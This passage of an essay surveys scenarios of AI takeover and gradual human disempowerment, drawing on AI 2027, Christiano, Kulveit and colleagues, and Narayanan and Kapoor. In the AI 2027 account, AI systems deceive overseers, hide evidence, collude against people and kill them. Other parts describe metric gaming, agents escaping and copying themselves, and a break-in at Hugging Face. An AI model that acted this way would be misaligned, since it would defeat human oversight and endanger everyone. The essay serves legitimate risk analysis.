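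Christiano and Shulman also disagreed about how bad a typical failure would be. Christiano's median outcome was that people would avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected the typical result to be a near miss, in which they had solved enough of the problem that AI would not kill people for a long while. Shulman thought such halfway outcomes were unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to fix the remaining problems, and people who had lost the power to fix them would go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine one lasting mixed outcome, in which AI takes over the United States and China while Japan's robot army stays under human command.

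Christiano told the Bankless podcast in 2023 how people would most likely die, which is a narrower question than how things would most likely go wrong.

### Winning by numbers

A late turn doesn't require any single AI to be superintelligent. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) considers what systems of roughly human ability could do. The argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

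Suppose that training took 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

copies running for a year = 10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 310 million

That is nearly the population of the United States, and these workers don't need sleep. Karnofsky argued that they could earn money, break into computers, recruit human allies and acquire their own equipment, much as a hostile human population could.

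A large number of AIs may achieve less than this suggests, because many kinds of work have bottlenecks that extra workers can't remove. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), 300,000 copies of an AI think about 50 times faster than people, so they do the work of some 15 million researchers. But they speed up progress in AI methods only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

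The argument also doesn't depend on wide deployment, since the copies could all be in their developer's data centre. But deployment gives them access to other systems. A million copies confined to the data centre would have to break into the payment system before they could threaten it, but they wouldn't need to if they already ran it.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* tells such a story almost month by month. Its authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival DeepCent is never far behind. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending OpenBrain does not slow down.

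| Date in the story | What people hand to AI | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | OpenBrain's programming, to 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | Very little, because the newest systems are secret |
| June–July 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's research, then much ordinary office work through a smaller public version | Companies almost stop hiring programmers |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily business, to Agent-4 | Safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them |
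| October 2027 | The design of Agent-4's successor | A newspaper publishes the warning and there is a public outcry |
| November 2027 | Wide freedom for Agent-5 in business, lobbying and military research | The warning signs have gone away |
| December 2027 | Advice to senior politicians and generals | Most people are optimistic and ignore the few who object |
| 2028 | The wider economy, new factories and weapons | Safety researchers doubt themselves because no disaster has come |
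| 2029 | Peace talks between the United States and China | People realise that the economy no longer needs them |
| 2030 | Nothing important is left to hand over | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

Competition decides the main turning point in AI 2027. When safety staff ask OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, their evidence is circumstantial and the rival DeepCent is two months behind, so a committee of company managers and officials votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-5 later gains influence by giving excellent advice, doing favours and keeping alarming evidence from the committee. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

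*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. At that point, Agent-5 works for OpenBrain and a small circle of powerful people, and the public doesn't get access to it until 2028. If the turn is dated by the killing, it comes late, when robots and AI are everywhere. But people lose control more than two years earlier, through a system that few of them have used. A few employees suspect the truth in time, and almost everyone else learns it when they are about to die.

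The story also considers whether rival AI systems would check one another. Only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two have different goals but agree to support each other against people. The story suggests that such rivals could jointly design a new AI that is bound to honour their bargain, then let it replace them both. It acknowledges that the replacement would be tricky, since either side could cheat halfway through or hide a data centre. The plan also requires the AI systems to have learned how to give a new AI exactly the goals they choose, which OpenBrain's human staff failed to do.

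### Could the same AI have won earlier?

Someone who expects a sudden attack might say that the years of deployment in this story make little difference to the outcome. If Agent-5 can defeat humanity in 2030, perhaps it could have done so in 2027.

This objection is weak for systems of roughly human ability, because most of their strength comes from the positions people have given them. An AI that could do little from inside a locked data centre could stop a country's food deliveries if it already dispatched the lorries. The objection is much stronger for a superintelligence. In the story, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it prefers to wait because people could probably still shut it down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by the co-author Scott Alexander, says a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, when it has automated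 enough of the economy to survive without them. This fits MIRI's view that deployment affects the timing of an attack more than its result.

Waiting is also risky for an AI. OpenBrain's staff caught Agent-4, and two changed votes on the committee would have stopped it.

Christiano conceded part of the objection in 2019. *What failure looks like* assumes reasonably broad deployment, which he wrote becomes less likely as progress gets faster. If progress were fast enough, he expected the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory, and the outcome to be closer to the stereotype he had rejected.

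### How the authors have revised their dates

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as capable as people, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They then moved their estimates further past 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than their earlier model had. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

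During 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. The largest change followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's own contribution to this speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent.

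All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These revisions change the expected dates but not the story of the takeover. But if the new dates are right, there is little time for a long handover like the one in Christiano's 2019 post.

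## The case for a gradual loss of human influence without any attack

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a failure he calls "going out with a whimper". Unlike in the two routes described so far, no AI system turns against people. People keep their jobs for a while, get richer, and slowly lose the ability to change where society is heading.

### When society optimises what it can measure

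Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever one works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps much more with easily measured goals than with the others.

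Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 80 per cent of them, so the police figure is 800. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries and lower the figure to 720. A reporting form so tedious that only 60 per cent of victims finish it would lower the figure to 600 without preventing any burglaries. An AI told to lower the figure would choose the form. If someone noticed and banned the form, the AI would look for a trick that was harder to notice.

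Christiano expects the same thing to happen in many institutions at once. Companies would make more and more of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Legislators would pass laws that only appeared to solve problems. Investors in very profitable companies would try to do good with the money, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded.

For a while, people would fix these problems with better measures and new rules. But as the economy grew more complicated, the problems would become too hard for human reasoning to fix. People would give that job to AI as well, which would again need a measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple target, would resist any large reform. Christiano doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. Thoughtful people could still argue about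 whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which human feedback made AI more convincing but no more accurate, is a small example of this, but it doesn't show that a whole society would lose the ability to correct itself. People have often replaced bad measures, and AI could help them do it, for instance by phoning every household in the city to ask about burglaries. The argument holds only if cheating improves faster than checking, and Christiano gives reasons to fear this but no evidence about which would improve faster.

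### Institutions that needed people

The AI systems in Christiano's story are mildly misaligned, since they pursue a stand-in for what people wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that people could permanently lose their influence even if developers learned to make each AI system do what its designers intended.

The argument starts with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to cooperate. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

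In the economy, people would lose influence as they lost wages. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and they spend their pay, so other companies make what people want. Earlier machines took over some jobs and left others for people. AI might eventually do nearly all jobs, and a company that still employed people would then have higher costs than its rivals. As wages shrank, companies would earn less by selling to people and more by selling chips, electricity and buildings to one another. People might still be richer than ever at this stage, even as their share of the growing economy shrank. Their lives would be in danger later, if they could no longer afford the land and energy that AI-run companies also use.

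Culture depends on people too, because they make it and choose what to pass on. Ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out, since a community that stopped working or having children did not last. If AI produced most songs, news and arguments, and also kept the economy going, harmful ideas could spread without that limit, possibly including the idea that people should hand over power as fast as possible.

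A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. If AI did their work, a government would have much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI would draft them, advise on them and interpret them. Officials might come to see human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

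Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble spreads between the three systems, so a healthy state may be unable to rescue people from a bad economy, and voters with strong convictions may be unable to rescue the state. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence both the law and public opinion, and friendlier laws then make them wealthier. Anyone who keeps relying on people loses ground to competitors who replace them.

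*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios, points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is harder to defend in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which ends in blackouts and war, because a society in that state might be unable to build chips. In Kulveit's scenario, the economy keeps running and is increasingly run by AI.

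### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented. The table gives invented figures, in billions, for a country before and after AI takes over most work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work and spending | 150 | 20 |
| Tax from company profits | 50 | 380 |
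| Total | 200 | 400 |
| Loss if people work and spend 10 per cent less | 15 (7.5 per cent of the total) | 2 (0.5 per cent) |
| Loss if companies move 10 per cent of their business abroad | 5 (2.5 per cent) | 38 (9.5 per cent) |

The government is twice as rich as before and can afford a generous income for everybody. But the finance minister would now worry about a phone call from the largest AI company and hardly at all about a general strike.

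Suppose that company asks for a law letting AI systems make decisions that only human managers could make before. The law raises profits and therefore tax revenue. The company spends some of the profit on campaigns, and on news and entertainment that make opponents look foolish. People could vote against the law, but their income comes from the state, which gets its money from the company, and much of what they know about the law comes from the company's AI. By the time the company asks for another law, it is richer and has fewer people to persuade, even though nobody has broken a law and every AI has done its assigned work.

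Governments funded by oil are a rough precedent, because many of them have little need of their citizens' taxes and give them little say. Norway is the usual counterexample, since it found oil and stayed a democracy. But it was already a democracy, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, ministries and army. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the state didn't need its people at all.

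### The production web

Kulveit and colleagues cite the "production web", a story about companies that no longer need people, which the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described in 2023. It begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software is good enough to manage the staff directly, so managers let it, and companies that automate more of their work can make deals faster than the rest. Before long, automated mining, construction, power and manufacturing companies are trading mainly with one another. Together they can make everything they need without buying from companies run by people.

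At first, shareholders and customers do well. Later, the companies have less and less reason to please anyone outside the web. Boards and regulators try to steer them but fail because their dealings are too fast and complex. The companies gradually use up or spoil things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air, until people can no longer survive.

The story shows that a group of companies can be dangerous even if none of them is run by a dangerous AI. But it barely covers the owners and governments, who would have strong reasons to intervene long before the air ran out. The main critique of gradual disempowerment addresses this point.

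### Would people still own everything?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, grants that people would stop earning wages but sees no reason they would stop being rich. People own nearly all shares, land and buildings today, and AI systems own none. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners. Competition does not obviously change this, because an owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

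Tom thinks the argument holds even if AI systems are paid. Anyone can copy a software worker, so competition would push its pay down towards its running cost, leaving it nothing to save. If AI systems did save, people could tax them at more than 50%. As long as people had most of the money, they would decide which culture was worth producing.

Kulveit replied that property keeps its value only while the state is willing to protect it. People with both wages and savings can survive losing either one, but people who live entirely on investments or state payments depend on the government to keep protecting those investments or making those payments. Owning something in name may also give little control over it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century, but the king now has little say in the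 taxes or how the money is used.

One commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. On this reading, the history resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual loss of influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a better example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. This did not require any executions. But many aristocrats stayed comfortable, so the example only shows that a group can lose influence this way, not that it can lose everything.

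The protection people get from owning wealth depends on rates of return. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all wealth and it grows by 5 per cent a year, while AI-run companies that answer to nobody control the other 1 per cent, which grows by 15 per cent. These companies would control about 13 per cent of the total after 30 years and about 70 per cent after 60. If both grew at the same rate, people would keep their 99 per cent.

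Kulveit thinks people would struggle to keep a fair share of such a fast-changing economy through their investments. Another commenter, replying on his behalf, pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Someone else replied that such rules exclude AI systems at least as strictly as people, and that an investor with an AI adviser and the same access should do as well as an AI. Nobody in the discussion rebutted this. The legal example is also weaker now, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

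Kulveit's reply about culture is stronger. Tom takes what people want as given and asks who can pay for it, but culture does much to shape what people want. Kulveit's example is political discussion on X, where he says people with almost no money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, influence some of the richest people in America. Tom answered that people would own the AI that produced the culture. The commenter replying for Kulveit asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. A shareholder in a clickbait company can profit from content she would never choose for herself.

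### A few people in charge

Tom accepts much of the mechanism but disputes the outcome. He can imagine AI stripping most people of their influence while those who own capital, run governments or control AI companies keep theirs. This would not require a coup, because the people who kept their influence could let markets run. The result would be terrible, but a human dictatorship or oligarchy is not an AI catastrophe as defined above unless it kills most people.

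Tom thinks a few people would stay in charge because they would be warned of the danger and have the means to act. If developers had solved alignment, the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the main AI companies could each ask a truthful, extremely capable AI adviser where events were heading. There might be only dozens of these people, so they could reach a deal far more easily than billions could. Tom guesses that everybody losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

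Kulveit thinks this is a mistaken view of large organisations. The person at the top of a state or a corporation often serves it more than commands it, and he expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution too. If the American government's AI serves the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is well on the way to dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that.

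Tom asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions. He also asked why an AI devoted to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aims, which include protecting its people. No one in the discussion answered either question directly, and they are the most important ones left open.

A co-author of the paper also argued that selfishness could lead to the same outcome. A leader might accept a bargain that made him rich and powerful for a century and left everything to his AI afterwards. Others would then have to take similar bargains to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to share the benefits. Tom replied that such a leader could just as well leave his affairs to an AI that would look after human interests. The co-author then said his main worry was that unsafe AI would perform much better than safe AI, so competitors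 would choose it even though safe AI existed. That fear is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim, because the AI in use would be misaligned, as Tom had said the convincing versions of the story require.

Tom also tried to build the best version of the argument himself. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they use most resources for purposes of no value to people and return a small part to their owners. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells customers what they are losing. The blocs cannot make a binding agreement because each country's AI would have to inspect the others in detail to trust them, and no country would let in a foreign AI it had not already inspected. Tom found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very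 likely.

Mowshowitz gives a very different estimate in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, though like Tom he doesn't derive it from data. He calls the gradual loss of power the baseline, which we should expect even if alignment is solved, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. That condition makes the two views look closer than they are. If "baseline" means more likely than not, both men can be right only if the chance of one of Tom's rival disasters is at least five in six.

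Even if a few people stay in charge, the rest may not be safe. One commenter feared that a ruler who didn't need ordinary people would eventually find a use he preferred for their resources. He might, for example, force them to live as computer simulations to save money. Tom thought keeping everyone alive would be so cheap that a small part of the ruler's fortune would cover it. Both could be right, because a ruler who could easily afford to support people might still choose not to.

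Tom would also put off much of the work on this problem, because an AI attack or a coup may leave no time to respond, whereas people can study a slow loss of influence as it happens, with AI to help. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is somewhat encouraged by events so far. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he argued people who expected AI to displace humanity would have predicted far more unemployment from today's systems. He added that he could be wrong if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

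Ball's observation is better evidence about how fast people might lose influence than about whether they eventually will. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe has its full effect only when institutions stop needing people, and they still need them today. This also limits Tom's advice to wait, because by the time the loss of influence was obvious, people might already have lost the wages, strikes and votes they would need to reverse it.

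### Would handing over to trustworthy AI be a loss?

Tom also questions the argument's assumption that losing human control would be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let a wiser and well-meaning AI decide. Compared with such an AI, we might all be like ten-year-olds, and few adults would let a ten-year-old make their family's biggest decisions.

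Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in a comment on Kulveit's forum announcement of the paper that the aristocracy's decline was not a disaster, because many aristocrats went on living well and the world contained other people whose interests mattered. If AI systems also have interests that count, a peaceful decline of human power might be good on the whole. But an aristocrat's grandchildren could become engineers or stand for parliament in the new society, while people who had fallen far behind AI could not catch up by changing jobs. And nobody knows whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

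Whether a gradual handover counts as a catastrophe depends largely on whether people could take the power back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control of her life because she can refuse the next operation. Likewise, people who delegate decisions to AI keep control if they can still dismiss it, even if they rarely do. If they can never dismiss it, they have permanently lost control, which is a catastrophe under the definition used here, however pleasant life becomes. Someone who thinks such a life would be better than the alternatives disagrees more with calling it a catastrophe than with the prediction that it will happen.

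AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. She also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured handing decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake. Supporters of this idea compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

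Rival executives had already objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei replied to the Axios report the day it appeared. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should answer to democratic processes and that efficiency no more justified giving up self-determination than it had justified autocracy. He opposed letting AI govern but saw clear benefits in letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

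Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched Amodei's public record, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements were evidence against it.

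Whoever is right about Amodei, letting AI do tasks but not govern offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, because advising a minister, drafting a law and running a tax office are all tasks. A country could hand all such work to AI for good reasons without ever voting on whether AI should govern. Executives who sincerely oppose a handover could therefore still help cause one by selling useful products.

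Some of the people building AI seem to expect this without liking it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to an employee of a large AI company who thought permanent rule by a hopefully kind AI was the only direction left. He told her he would not have chosen it, but it was better than everyone dying. Ball calls this attitude the "silent consensus", and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

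On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This addresses the problem more directly than a promise to keep humans in charge, because people who aren't too far behind AI can still check its work and do some of it themselves. But the limit would have to hold for every competitor, or the companies and countries that ignored it would pull ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

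## The case that neither route is likely

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, expect people to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades and think people can control it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that calling AI "normal" does not mean calling it minor.

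Narayanan and Kapoor describe this future as the median outcome and give no probabilities. That is a weaker claim than saying a catastrophe is very unlikely. Someone could expect no takeover in the median outcome and still put the chance of one at 30 per cent. Christiano's median outcome in 2019 also had no takeover. But Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

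### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and adoption, which people often conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, which improve what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use the products, and reorganising their work around them takes even longer. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a breakthrough in invention may change little for years.

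Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes and disputes the main evidence for this, which comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to understand and therefore harder to test. One program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases once hospitals used it.

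Learning is also slower when mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make them safe on easy roads before they could collect data on harder ones. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025) is a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn a job by doing real work inside organisations, but Cotra thinks it may not have to.

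The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, the two decades show how much data the AI of that period needed, and later systems may need far less. This is a good answer to the claim about learning but not to the claim about adoption, because a hospital may want years of results even from a system that learned its job in a week.

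### What slow adoption would prevent

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question about AI is how much power it has to change its surroundings. If they are right, a system that launched a sudden attack would have little access and little practice. A newly trained system has only the access its developer gives it. To move large sums, run a factory or command troops, it needs banks, manufacturers and armies to connect it to their systems, which they will do one task at a time, after testing. Few simulations teach a system how to manage contractors or win over officials, and a system plotting an attack would have little room for mistakes while it learned.

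But Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that human criminals can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The same applies to an AI that breaks into computers, so slow adoption can't be the whole defence against a sudden attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about human attackers depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have the same programs and better access to their own systems, so the programs ended up strengthening security. Security was weaker on the early internet, when for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the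 capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from an AI, for example, still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Slow adoption also makes an unnoticed handover less likely, because it gives people time to adjust. As AI takes over some of the tasks in a job, the job shifts towards the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If a hospital's sepsis program misses patients, the hospital can stop relying on it, and other hospitals will then check such programs more carefully before buying one. Over several decades, institutions would make thousands of such corrections.

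People can also hand over decisions without any institution agreeing to it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. One of the project's members, a doctor, reports that this use has mostly bypassed the institutions where doctors work. A hospital board that spends two years evaluating a sepsis program may not know that its doctors already ask a chatbot about treatment plans.

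Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into figures on how many people use AI. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. That is right about influence, but it doesn't show dependence, because an official who consults a chatbot once can still set tariffs without it.

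Cotra asked Narayanan about a future in which company heads are in charge on paper but must let AI make every decision because their competitors do. He said we are "definitely headed for that world" but that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk, and compared it to companies today being unable to compete without the internet. The comparison is weak because a company that depends on the internet still needs people to run it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mainly about what happens when companies no longer need people.

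Narayanan expects that change to take decades and thinks it is too early to plan for companies run entirely by AI. He says people in the 1770s could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. His argument against gradual disempowerment is therefore mostly that it is far away, and someone could accept all of it and still expect people to lose their influence eventually.

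### The continuity hypothesis

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect, in their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour in AI will appear while it is still weak, so people can respond before it becomes catastrophic. The forum post *Continuity Assumptions* claims that most reasoning about AI strategy follows from what people assume on this point.

Narayanan told Cotra that he expects so much warning partly because progress is gradual by default and partly because people can choose to make it gradual. He assumes that every model will be able to escape and copy itself. If weak models escape first, defenders can build what he calls an "immune system" and strengthen it as the models improve. But if developers prevent every escape until one succeeds, the first AI to escape may be very strong.

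He added that without continuity, governments would have to take costly precautions against something that gives no sign of coming, as if aliens might land tomorrow. This explains why a government would want the hypothesis to be true, but it isn't evidence for it.

One objection is that steady progress can still produce a rapid change in who would win a conflict. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares this to chess ratings. Leaving draws aside, the standard Elo rating system gives:

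chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Suppose an AI's ability to outwit people could have such a rating, and that it rose by 200 points every three months.

| Month | AI's rating compared with people's | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 below | 9 per cent |
| 3 | 200 below | 24 per cent |
| 6 | Equal | 50 per cent |
| 9 | 200 above | 76 per cent |
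| 12 | 400 above | 91 per cent |

The AI goes from probable loser to probable winner in a year, although its ability never jumps. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own forecasts, which contain no discontinuities. It compares them to the slope of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

The table also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In month 0, an AI that tried to overpower people would fail about ten times out of eleven, and people would probably notice the attempt. The hypothesis can therefore hold even if the curve is steep, as long as weak systems make attempts and people can respond within months. It fails if the systems wait until they are likely to win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

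### What changed in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before wide deployment. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

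The admission about development affects their 2025 argument that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and that the speed of progress in AI methods is therefore not directly relevant. If a model can do damage during a test, that speed matters, because the next model tested may be much more capable than the last.

Narayanan's view of cyberattacks has changed too. In 2025, he told Cotra that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place". He also said that if growing capabilities shifted the balance towards attackers, he would be convinced that people should consider slowing AI development at some level of capability. By September 2026, he and Kapoor thought it plausible, though not certain, that AI agents would upset the balance, and they saw enough evidence to call for urgent action.

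Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support the continuity hypothesis. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely even to the small harms they caused. This is some support, since weak systems did give people a warning. But people know only about the incidents that agents failed to hide, so these can't show how often agents succeed in hiding them. A warning also helps only if companies act on it, and Kapoor and Narayanan now have less reason to assume that they will.

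In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL, to study what limits AI's effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether a person takes AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies accept the potential but overlook the obstacles, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. So do some of the industry's strongest critics. Other people rely on the obstacles and want to fit AI into existing institutions. The "missing quadrant" is the group who take both seriously, which Kapoor and colleagues think is too small.

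Kapoor and colleagues doubt that capability alone will set the pace of change. They think the main limit will be how fast people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find ways to make them faster. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they say it does much worse on open-ended tasks than on those with easily checked answers. They think alignment should be only one of many defences, with resilience at the centre.

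### When the first adopter is an AI company

The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a takeover could begin in the organisations that adopt AI fastest. The AI Futures Project argues that caution in hospitals and courts has little bearing on AI companies, because their staff are expert users who face little regulation and start using new models quickly. An intelligence explosion could therefore start while most of the economy still uses older systems.

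Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when AI would have transformed every job, which depends on the most cautious employers, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. She feared that companies would use AI almost entirely to build better AI, selling just enough products to keep investors interested. The public would see little of the change until a far more capable system arrived, perhaps within a few years.

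Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement. He predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. He thought Cotra's scenario was unlikely because much of the learning has to happen through deployment.

This reply shows that slow adoption alone would not prevent a sudden attack, and the 2026 admission about development and testing strengthens that point. But the attack might still fail, because the attacker would need workers and machines from outside the company. The two sides therefore disagree most about how well abilities learned inside a company would work outside it.

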